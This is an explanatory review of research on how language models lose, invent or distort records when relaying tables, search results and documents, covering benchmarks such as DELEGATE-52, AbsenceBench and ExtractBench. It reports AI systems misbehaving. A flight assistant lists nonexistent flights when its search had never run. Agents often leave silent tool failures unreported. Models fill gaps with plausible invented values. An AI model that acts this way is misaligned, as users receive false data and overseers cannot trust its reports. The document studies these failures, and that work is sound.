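The model invented whole flights only when the search had not delivered the table the user was asking about. In one such conversation, the user asked for flights from London to Rome for less than 10,800 points. The saved search result contained 27 of them, all at 7,500 points, but the search had never run. The model listed two nonexistent flights, at 10,000 and 9,500 points, then filtered and sorted them for the rest of the conversation. AwardWise's prompt at the time included examples that encouraged this. After Hoang fixed the prompt, the model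 still invented an average of 1.4 flights in 19 answers for which its context held no search results. In the same situation, the side-channel version showed an empty table.

The audit also explains why the two scoring methods give such different results. Without the rule that a wrong count scores zero, retyping averages 82.7% and side-channel delivery 98.2%, so the gap shrinks from 46.6 points to 15.5. This *partial credit* score compares only the flights that appear in both the output and the correct answer, so the list of 55 flights gets full marks for fields and loses nothing for the 19 missing flights. The strict score gives the same list zero, and would do so even if only one flight were missing.

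The strict score suits a task in which any missing record could matter, and Hoang defends it by arguing that a traveller can't book a flight that never appears. The partial score is closer to the accuracy of the values that do appear. Neither score is the share of flights that reached the traveller, so a reader would also need item recall, averaged over all the answers, to know how much of the data got through.

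Retyping was also slower and more expensive. An answer took 31.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 for side-channel delivery, because the model had to generate the whole table. For tables of more than 100 rows, Hoang puts the cost of each correct answer at $2.53 with retyping and about $0.012 with the side channel. The $2.53 figure is based on a single correct answer, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

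### How reliable are the flight results?

Hoang's tie to AwardWise is a reason for caution, because the company uses the design that won. The scoring also relies on the company's filter software, which the side-channel version uses to answer the user. An error in that software could make a correct retyped answer look wrong without lowering the side-channel version's score. Hoang checked for this by using expected row counts worked out by hand from the saved data and by auditing the 99 failures, but no one has independently rebuilt the filter. AwardWise's data suppliers do not allow it to release the flight records, so other researchers would have to repeat the method on their own data.

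The measurements also changed during the study. In one group of conversations, retyping at first scored 59% and side-channel delivery 52%. Hoang then found three errors in the reference answers, and after they were corrected, retyping scored 48% and side-channel delivery 100%. As a company researcher, Hoang had every reason to look for errors that favoured retyping, the rival design, but the study describes the errors in detail and applies the corrections to both versions.

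On the 19 conversations that stayed the same throughout, the repairs to the test and the assistant raised side-channel delivery from 81.4% to 91.3%, which Hoang can explain. The repairs should also have raised retyping by about four points, but it fell from 47.7% to 41.7%, and this drop remains unexplained. The gap between the two versions was 33.7 points before the repairs and 49.6 points after, so its direction is well supported but its exact size is not.

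All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The decline from Flash to GPT-4o-mini and the better results of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that a current model would handle longer tables before failing, though how much longer is unknown. The results also come only from flight records, whose 15 fields give a model more to copy than a search result with three.

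### Losses over repeated edits

Tests of document editing include more recent models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examines what happens when a user asks a model to make a series of edits to a document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code. Most are between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need.

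The difficulty in such a test is to know what the edited document should look like. Laban and colleagues avoided this with *round-trip editing*, in which every edit has an inverse:

1. The model carries out an edit. For example, it splits a charity's ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the original, the model reverses the edit. Here it merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
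3. Software compares the result with the original document. If the model made no mistakes, they match.

The next round trip starts from the result of the last one, so errors can build up. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version that remains after k edits, the *reconstruction score* is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, usually given as a percentage. Each of the 52 fields has its own measure. For a recipe, the software extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" costs nothing, but changing it to "800 g" lowers the score.

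Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips (20 edits). The table shows the three best performers and two older models from OpenAI.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

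After 20 edits, similarity scores had dropped by about 25% on average for the best three models and about 50% across all 19. A 25% drop doesn't mean that a quarter of the records were missing. The first column is a better guide to the loss from a single relaying step. In that column, the best models lost between 3 and 6 points after a round trip of two edits.

The loss was also uneven. Many round trips left the document almost intact, and then a single one would cause a drop of 10 points or more. These large drops made up over 80% of the total loss and occurred at least once in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's. A user who checked only the first few edits could therefore miss them.

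Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files without loss over the 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a score of at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and on documents with a repetitive structure than on ordinary prose, but structure alone did not prevent losses. In separate single round trips with GPT 5.2, structured records such as ledgers averaged 91.5%, compared with 94.4% for creative and media documents and 97.3% for science and engineering documents.

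The result closest to Hoang's comes from a smaller test with GPT 5.4. Laban and colleagues chose five documents that were essentially lists of entries, such as a ledger, a calendar and a playlist, and removed entries to make shorter versions. After two edits, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on those of about 10,000. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% and 59.9%. So the number of records still mattered for a model released in 2026, and it mattered more after the model had rewritten them many times.

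Laban and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from missing content. They counted the entries before and after, and attributed any fall in the number to deletion and the rest of the loss to content that was present but wrong. Deletion explained 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. This method can miss omissions, because an invented entry that replaces a missing one leaves the count unchanged. Still, a shrunken document is easier to notice than one with a few wrong values, so the pattern resembles the one in the flight experiment, where the weaker models tended to fail in more obvious ways.

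Access to software did not help by itself. When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools to read files, write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by six points on average. GPT 5.2 lost the least, going from 66.1% to 63.4%, and GPT 5.4 went from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often used the tools to write the whole file out again. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10%. The edits also required judgement, such as deciding which category an expense belonged to, so a short program could not do all the work. Side-channel delivery succeeded in the flight assistant, where the software kept the records and the model never had the chance to rewrite them.

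After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft Research published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It says the simple tool setup does not represent commercial products, which can add verification and specialised software. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% for Python.

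A round trip also requires more than relaying records. A model that puts an expense in the wrong file has misclassified it, even if it copied every figure correctly, and the score doesn't distinguish errors in the first edit from errors in the second. The measured losses therefore probably overstate what models lose in plain relaying. On the other hand, a model judge found that about one edit in six was only partly carried out, which makes the edit easier to reverse and may inflate the scores. *DocOps* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of test, in which agents edited files in their native formats. Their performance fell substantially on longer tasks that required them to keep track of changes and preserve the document's structure.

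### Do larger models lose more?

One paper from early 2025 appears, from its title, to have found that larger models are less faithful. In fact, Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, found that inconsistency with the data mostly falls as models grow. The word "exponentially" describes the shape of the fall. They fitted the curve

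F(x) = C·e^(βx) + D

where x is the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), F(x) is the level of inconsistency, and D is the level that remains however large the model becomes. Where the curve fitted well, β was between −1.8 and −0.6. A negative β means that inconsistency drops quickly at first and then levels off. If x is in billions, even the slowest of these rates removes about 90% of the avoidable inconsistency by 4 billion parameters. That agrees with their observation that the improvement flattens out at around 3 to 4 billion.

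The evidence comes from 19 models in three older families (Pythia, OPT and BLOOM), the largest with 13 billion parameters. Mahapatra and colleagues trained each model further on five datasets of records paired with text, and scored the output with four automatic measures. On two datasets with narrow subjects, restaurants and video games, however, inconsistency sometimes rose with model size when the system always chose the most probable text instead of sampling. The researchers suggest that this procedure reinforces errors in the training data, or that larger models overfit such narrow material, but they did not test either explanation. BLOOM's results also often fitted neither this curve nor the alternative the researchers tried.

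The four measures check whether the records support the text, so, like groundedness, they reveal little about omissions. Larger or more capable models also do better on tests that count missing records. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.0% of the retyped flight tables right and Flash 45.7%. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5 Nano finished with 10.0%, GPT 5 Mini with 45.1% and GPT 5 with 48.3%. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, and the models may differ in other ways, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of known size, and the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, made far more copying errors than the one with 14 billion.

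Models have improved more over time than size alone would predict beyond 4 billion parameters. Laban and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% on their benchmark in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. The flattening in the older models was therefore not a limit on later ones.

RISE, a research group at the University of Basel, has tested models from late 2026 on a related task, extracting bibliographic records, such as authors, dates and publication details, from images of printed pages. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 82.77, GPT-6 Astra 82.68 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 82.54. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same week scored 78.67 and 31.63, so the setup of a run can matter more than the choice among the leading models. The scores can't be compared with the flight results, where the values were already in the context as text, because these models also had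 to read old print and decide what belonged in each field, and the scores don't separate those steps from copying.

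## What happens to placeholders, empty fields and low-confidence items?

In the heat pump example, the model left out the result with a placeholder title and the score that marked another result as doubtful. A model can mishandle a gap or a warning in at least five ways. The table shows how each would look if the user had asked for every result with every field.

| Outcome | Input record | What the model writes |
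|---|---|---|
| Dropped record | [title unavailable], 2025-01-19, 0.84 | Nothing (the list goes straight from result 2 to result 4) |
| Dropped field | [title unavailable], 2025-01-19, 0.84 | "2025-01-19, 0.84" |
| Filled gap | [title unavailable], 2025-01-19, 0.84 | "Heat pump maintenance guide, 2025-01-19, 0.84" |
| False absence | [title unavailable], 2025-01-19, 0.84 | "An untitled document, 2025-01-19, 0.84" |
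| Stripped doubt marker | Garden heating on a budget, 2021-04-08, 0.31 | "Garden heating on a budget, 2021-04-08" |

Calling a document "Untitled" because its title field holds a placeholder is an error that is easy to overlook. The placeholder means only that the search software failed to get a title, and the document probably has one. "Untitled" implies that no title exists, so a user who reads it has no reason to look for one.

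No published experiment seems to have isolated how a placeholder affects whether a model passes on a record. The available evidence comes from related tasks, such as extracting data from documents, spotting deleted lines and answering questions from scored records.

### Present, null and missing values

A field in a JSON record, such as a title, can contain a value, be marked as explicitly empty with *null*, or be left out. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) calls these states present, null and missing, and uses them to separate two errors. The model has omitted something if its output lacks a field that has a value in the correct answer, and it has made something up if it supplies a value where the correct answer is null.

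An omission loses true information, while an invented value passes false information to the next program that reads the output. A developer who discourages empty fields to reduce omissions may get more invented values, and encouraging empty fields may have the reverse effect.

Placeholders written as text complicate this scheme. Ordinary software treats "[title unavailable]" as a present value because it is a string in a string field. "N/A" is worse, because it can mean "not available" or "not applicable". A one-way ticket has no return date to find, whereas somebody could still find the title of result 3. *NANO* (2026), which describes a method for machine learning on tables, treats "not applicable" as a separate state and links it to the columns that explain it, as the ticket type would here. Hayat, Khan and Hasan (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models for Analyzing Longitudinal Experiential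 Data in Education*, took the simpler approach of writing "Skipped the question" wherever a student survey lacked an answer, so the text gave the reason. A model that replaces all of these with a dash loses information even though it keeps the field.

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 PDF documents. Each model received a document and a schema of 12 to 369 fields, and had to return the contents as JSON. Of the 210 outputs, 107 (51%) were valid JSON that fitted the schema. Across all outputs, 4.6% of fields passed the check for correct content, compared with 72.9% in the valid outputs. No model produced a valid output for any of the seven company financial reports, which had the 369-field schema.

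Those reports account for 84% of all the fields scored, so they largely determine the 4.6% figure. Without them, 28.0% of fields passed. Some of the other failures were unrelated to reading or writing. For example, Anthropic's system rejected 20 requests because the PDF had more than 100 pages. Ferguson and colleagues also give no separate rates for omitted and invented values. So although their benchmark offers a way to classify how models treat empty fields, its published results don't show how often models confuse null with missing.

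An experiment by Ferguson and colleagues suggests how a schema could cause a model to fill in missing values. When they turned on the providers' schema enforcement, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because providers rejected some schemas outright. Another reason, they suggest, is that a model writing freely can skip a field or return null when it runs into difficulty, but under an enforced schema it must write every mandatory field. If the schema also forbids null, the model must supply a value, and a plausible one would pass the format check.

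### Filled gaps and false absences

Language models can be quite good at filling gaps when asked to. *Data Language Models* (2026) compares methods for estimating missing values in tables, using a normalised error where lower is better. General-purpose models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had average errors of 0.235 to 0.296, compared with 0.302 to 0.424 for classical statistical methods. According to the paper, the language models rely on what is plausible in the table's domain. An invented number may therefore be close to the true one, which makes it harder to notice.

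Titles, names and identifiers are different, because general knowledge of heat pumps can't reveal the title of one document. *Auto-Fill* (2026) notes that models either cannot recall the exact value of such niche facts or tend to hallucinate one. In both papers, the task was to fill the gap, so neither measures how often a model does so when the user has asked for the record as it stands. In one example of unrequested filling, Hoang's flight assistant listed flights that did not exist when the search had never run.

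The input can wrongly show a value as missing. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited scientific databases that AI agents reach through a platform called ToolUniverse. BiGG Models, a database of computer models of metabolism, returned null for the organism of one entry, although its own website showed the organism in search results. A model that copied the null would be faithful to its input, but if it wrote that the entry had no organism, it would present a fault in the database's interface as a fact about biology. The same problem arises when a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent calls them "the records", as if there were no others.

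The auditors observed that their agent usually reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention quiet ones, such as a list that the software might have cut short. The observation is qualitative and they give no rate, but it suggests that users are more likely to be told about an error message than about a null or a shortened list.

### Why a dropped placeholder is hard to notice

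A visible marker makes a gap much easier to find. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. They gave each model both versions and asked it to list exactly what was missing. An ordinary program could do this by comparing the two texts line by line. The benchmark has 4,302 tasks, averaging about 5,000 tokens of input.

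The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code changes. The difficulty was specific to missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines that didn't belong instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes.

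They then put a marker wherever they had removed text. One version used the words "missing line" in angle brackets and the other used ten underscores.

| Model | Average F1, no marker | "Missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The average relative gain over the three models and two markers was 35.7%, so a score of 40 would rise to about 54. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. A deleted line leaves no token to attend to, and a marker supplies one. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, so the model only has to copy the corresponding lines from the original.

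Newer models have beaten some of these scores. AbsenceBench's official website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026. But *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which tests whether a coding agent can rebuild benchmarks from a short formal description, includes results for Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on number sequences, and either 44.7 or 23.4 on code changes, depending on the prompt. These scores come from a reconstruction of the benchmark, so they aren't strictly comparable with the originals, and Claude 4 Sonnet is well behind the leading models of late 2026. Good models can probably now find a deleted line in a poem without difficulty, but Claude 4 Sonnet still struggled to find deleted lines of code.

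A model that drops the row for result 3 does the reverse of this experiment by removing a marker. The next reader, whether a person or another model that turns the list into a report, is worse off than the models in AbsenceBench, which had the original for comparison. Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines and found that models did worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing, so one missing row in a long list may be especially easy to overlook.

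*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a similar example from medical records. A model that judged clinical notes as a whole passed every version of a note. A second procedure, which checked the facts one by one, found that a fact was missing, and a physician who did not know the results agreed. But that procedure needs a list of facts. If an earlier model has already dropped the placeholder row, the row won't be on the list and the check will miss the omission.

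### Low scores in question answering

A record with a low confidence score poses a different problem, because its content is complete and the warning is easy to read. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, tested whether such warnings help models answer questions. They split source passages into separate facts and gave each one fields for the dates it was true, a confidence score from 0.2 to 1.0, any conflicts between sources, and its origin. The standard prompt named these fields but did not explain how to use them.

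Under the standard prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's written reasoning referred to confidence scores in 14% of cases and to dates in 50%. When prompted to give more weight to high-confidence facts, the model referred to confidence in 70% of cases and handled the score correctly in 94% of those. But its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.192 on questions about facts that change over time and by 0.032 on questions that require several steps.

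One example shows how this can happen. The question was which team the American football player Peyton Manning played for as of 2012. One record named the Indianapolis Colts, with a confidence of 0.9 and a start date of 2010. Another named the Denver Broncos, with a lower confidence and a start date of 2012. The model followed the score and chose the Colts, when it should have followed the date. (The new prompt also told the model to use other fields, such as the source, so the scores may not explain the whole drop.)

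In another test, Zerhoudi and colleagues inverted all the confidence scores, giving reliable facts low scores and doubtful ones high scores. Accuracy over 3,000 questions did not change. If low-confidence items go missing because models discard records with low scores, the inversion should have made the models discard the reliable facts and answer worse. The result is evidence against that explanation, at least in question answering. But a model that ignores a score when it picks an answer could still drop that record, or its score, when it writes out a list.

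The experiment also included a condition in which every record had the same structure but blank dates, scores and sources. Accuracy was 0.078 lower on multi-step questions and 0.008 lower on questions about changing facts than with the original passages. Besides having blank fields, the records broke up the connected text of the passages, and switching from JSON to Markdown removed the loss on multi-step questions. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the model would have reproduced a record with blank fields, because its answer needed only one fact.

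### Pages that search assistants read but don't cite

Search assistants regularly don't cite most of the pages they find. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied about 14,000 answers that assistants from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users in March and April 2025. For each answer, they subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of relevant pages in the assistant's search log. Perplexity's Sonar models logged a median of 10 pages and cited a median of 5. Google's Gemini models logged a median of 4 pages, and 92% of their answers cited nothing. After adjustment for topic and answer length, both families left about three relevant pages uncited on a typical query.

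Strauss and colleagues treat this gap as a failure to credit publishers. It is much weaker evidence that models drop records, because most of these users asked a question rather than requesting a list of pages. If three pages report the same opening hours, one citation is enough, and a page may prove useless once the assistant has read it, so a model that cites five of ten pages may be selecting well. Strauss and colleagues did not check relevance, but assumed that each provider had already removed irrelevant pages from the log.

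The gap can also overstate how much information an answer leaves out, because the answer may use a page without citing it. OpenAI's GPT-4o models had a median gap of zero, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trims its logs to the pages the answer cites. About 7% of the citations in those answers pointed to pages that were not in the logs.

Researchers would need each page's score to test whether low-scored results are the ones left out. Strauss and colleagues recommend a standard search log that could record these scores alongside the pages retrieved and cited. On identical queries, the number of extra citations per extra page visited ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, depending on the model. The system's design therefore affects how much of the search reaches the user, whether or not the omitted pages were worth citing.

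### Qualifiers lost in summaries

In prose, doubt appears as wording instead of a number. A cautious researcher may write that patients in a trial "benefited" from a therapy, which limits the claim to those patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined whether models keep such limits. They compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the scientific abstracts and articles that the models had summarised. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

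- dropped a quantity, so that a finding about some people became one about people in general
- moved a result from the past tense to the present
- turned a finding into a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The next table shows how many summaries of the 100 abstracts had one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with a prompt that told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

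| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the excess over the original abstracts ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points across the prompts. Asking for accuracy worsened the result for five of the six models given that prompt, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Overall, none of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts.

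Brevity alone doesn't explain why models drop qualifiers when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those medical experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

This is the best available evidence that models remove markers of doubt, but it covers wording, not fields. A model can change "benefited" to "benefit" while rephrasing a sentence, but it has to either copy or drop a confidence score of 0.31. The tested models date from 2023 to early 2025, and results varied widely between model families, so the percentages are unlikely to hold for current models.

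### Possible causes

If a model leaves result 3 out of a list, the placeholder may not be the cause. Hoang's flight assistant omitted many complete records from long tables, so some rows with placeholders would be omitted by chance. When a list has several placeholders, the repeated text may also make it harder for the model to track its position while copying.

The record may also have been missing from the input. In the ToolUniverse audit, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 databases and tools. They traced 52 to the tools' programming interfaces and 25 to wrappers, the software that connects those interfaces to an agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 cases, while the agent misread what it received in five. For example, the wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, left out a field that shows which submissions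 count towards a variant's overall classification, so no model could have passed that field on.

The auditors chose these tools because the documentation suggested possible failures, so their counts don't show how common such failures are in general.

A model may instead have learned to filter out noise, because retrieval brings in irrelevant text and a model that ignores it will usually answer better. If the model also filters when asked for every record, it would leave out results that look weak or incomplete. The uncited pages in search assistants could result from this filtering or from ordinary selection. The inverted scores count against the score itself triggering the filtering, though a visibly broken title might still trigger it.

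Data cleaning could have a similar influence. *Auto-Fill* cites earlier estimates that up to 45% of real-world tables contain missing cells, and describes filling them as one of the key tasks in cleaning data. Analysts also commonly delete incomplete rows before calculating anything. Training on many examples of such work could explain why models sometimes fill gaps or drop records in tables they should only copy, but no study has linked the training examples to either behaviour. Training that rewards tidy answers could have the same effect.

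A model may also skip a placeholder because it is uncertain, though the evidence for this comes from work on images. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. In one case, the model denied that a picture contained a spoon, although its attention was on the part of the image where the spoon was. Si and colleagues conclude that the model often detects an object but lacks the confidence to name it. By analogy, a model could read "[title unavailable]" correctly but move on to the next record because it is unsure how to continue.

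The analogy is loose because the model must turn an image into a word to name a spoon, whereas the text of a placeholder is already in the input and the model only has to repeat it. The study also found that an existing method for reducing omissions made the model claim more objects that were not there, which may be the more useful result. Trying to stop a model from dropping incomplete records could likewise encourage it to complete them, so a test should count invented values as well as missing rows.

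### A test with matched lists

An experiment could separate most of these causes by giving models pairs of lists that are identical except for one record. It could run as follows:

1. Write lists of 5, 20 and 50 search results, each with a unique identifier, a title, a date and a relevance score. Put them directly into the prompt, so that no retriever or wrapper can lose anything.
2. In each list, pick one target record at random. Make a complete version with a real title and a high score, a version in which a placeholder replaces the title, and a version in which only the score is low.
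3. Ask the model to return every record with every field exactly as given.
4. Use software to find the target by its identifier, and record whether the model copied it correctly, dropped it, dropped a field, filled the gap or reworded the placeholder.

The main result would be the difference between two omission rates:

Δ = P(target omitted | placeholder) − P(target omitted | complete)

A value near zero would mean that models omit placeholder records no more often than complete ones. A clearly positive value would be the first direct evidence that a placeholder makes omission more likely. The same calculation with the low-score version would show the effect of a low confidence score. The position, list length and other records stay the same, so they could not explain the difference.

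If a model omits 2% of complete targets and 7% of placeholder targets, the test would need about 270 lists of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Lists of 50 records would have a higher rate of ordinary loss, so they would need more repetitions than lists of five.

Further versions could distinguish between the causes. If models filter noise, they should drop more low-scored records when the user asks "what did you find?" than when the user asks for every record. If data cleaning is responsible, models should omit records with null or "N/A" more often than records with a low score or an equally short real title. To test whether repetition matters, researchers could compare lists with one placeholder, several identical placeholders, and several differently worded ones. If the model's token probabilities are available, they could also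 measure how likely it was to begin the target record just before it skipped to the next one.

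## Does training for fluent, helpful text favour plausibility over faithful copying?

One possible explanation for lost and invented records is that training rewards text that reads well, and an incomplete list often reads as well as a complete one. The argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining minimises the average error per token, so dropping a record can cost less than choosing an unexpected word.
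2. Texts that people write about data often leave facts out or add others, and models learn to do the same.
3. People who compare answers prefer tidy, concise ones and rarely check them for completeness, so the reward model learns that preference.
4. Most tests give no credit for admitting a gap, which encourages developers to train models that guess.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The claim about pretraining follows from the definition of the loss, although that loss also teaches models to copy. Researchers have documented the mismatched texts in older datasets and the scoring rules of major tests. The claim about raters is mostly conjecture, and some experiments suggest the opposite. It is also conjecture that any of this causes a current model to leave a record out of a list.

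### What pretraining rewards

The pretraining loss for a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token adds nothing if the model was certain of it, and it adds more the less probable the model considered it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this objective does not separate important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

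Suppose a training document repeats all five heat pump results. After result 2, the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the token that begins result 3 and 0.2 to the token that begins result 4. The correct token adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss. Elsewhere in the document, a sentence could use either "trial" or "study", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The correct word adds −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The choice of synonym therefore adds about three times as much to the loss, although the uncertainty after result 2 would make the model skip result 3 in one sampled answer out of five. The loss also does not include the rest of the skipped record, because during training the model always continues from the correct text.

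But the loss also strongly rewards copying wherever text repeats. If a document contains the same random ten-digit identifier twice, guessing the digits of the second occurrence would add 10 × ln 10, or about 23, to the summed loss, while copying them would add almost nothing.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model called HAPAX that was trained without this incentive, with no loss on tokens it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text. The researchers tested it on 1,000 sequences of random tokens that began to repeat. Its accuracy at predicting the next token was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and a variant's was 89% lower. Removing the same number of tokens at random did not have this effect, so the ability to copy came largely from the repeated text.

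Pretraining therefore teaches models to copy, even though it gives no special weight to a dropped record. But unlike a sequence of random tokens, a list has a natural stopping point after every record. In the training data, the text that follows a record depends on why the writer was repeating the list, and many writers repeat only the items they need. Models could learn from such documents to skip records, but the HAPAX experiment did not test this.

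A more general result also has limited force here. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a pretrained model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Roughly, they show that

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid text from invalid text

Models often fail to distinguish true from false statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, because no pattern separates the true date from the 364 false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum error rate doesn't apply when a record in the prompt contains the right answer and the model can tell a correct copy from an incorrect one.

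A language model can still make mistakes about text in its prompt. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of that model, since a related model that went through the letters one by one answered correctly.

### Reference texts that don't match their data

Data-to-text systems learned from records paired with human-written text, known as *reference text*. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) paired about 4,900 professional summaries of basketball games with an average of 628 records each. An automatic extractor, which catches around 60% of the records that a text expresses, found only about 13 in a typical summary. Sports writing normally leaves out most of the data, so a system that imitates these summaries learns to select records rather than relay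 all of them.

The usual score encouraged imitation too. *BLEU* measures how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference text, and Wiseman and colleagues observe that it "primarily rewards fluent text generation". They compared the best neural system with a simple set of templates:

| System | Correct records per summary | Share of stated records that were correct | BLEU (out of 100) |
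|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 49.6 | 99.3% | 6.8 |
| Best neural system | 12.8 | 71.8% | 14.5 |

The neural system scored twice as high on BLEU but expressed about a quarter as many correct records. One of its summaries has the right tone for a sports page but includes the claim that "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets". The figures are approximate because *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) reports errors in the original dataset and the scoring code, which were later corrected.

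Reference texts also add facts. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, studied WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of biographical facts with sentences from Wikipedia. They found that 62% of the reference texts contained information that was not in the table. In one case, the table says that Michael Dahlquist was a drummer born in Seattle, and the reference text adds that he played in the band Silkworm. Dhingra and colleagues scored three possible outputs, which all gave his dates correctly but ended differently:

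| Ending of the output | Does the table support it? | BLEU (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 |
| "a drummer" | Yes | 0.71 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 |

The false sentence gets the highest score because its wording is closest to the reference text. PARENT, a measure designed by Dhingra and colleagues, also compares the output with the table and ranks the false sentence last.

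Even the 38% of reference texts that added nothing beyond the table tended to omit much of it. Systems that included more facts therefore scored lower on BLEU, although human judges did not mark them down. ROUGE, another common overlap measure, had a correlation of −0.59 with human preferences across 13 versions of one system. Developers who chose settings by ROUGE could therefore have picked the versions that people liked least.

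Cleaning mismatched texts should solve the problem if they are its only cause. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides more than 120,000 training examples, each pairing a Wikipedia table with a cleaned sentence. Annotators took a sentence from Wikipedia, highlighted the table cells that supported it, and deleted whatever the table did not support. They deleted something from 85.3% of the sentences, and the average length fell from 26.6 tokens to 15.9.

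Models trained on these sentences still made things up. Human judges found 76.2% of the better model's outputs entirely faithful, compared with 93.6% of the reference sentences. They also judged 49.2% of its outputs less informative than the reference, compared with 18.3% when they judged one reference against another. Bad reference texts are therefore not the only cause of fabrication and omission. Parikh and colleagues did not train the same model on the uncleaned sentences, so their results don't show how much the cleaning helped.

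All of these were small, specialised systems. Whether the instruction data for current chat models has similar faults is an open question.

### Diffusion and autoregressive models on ToTTo

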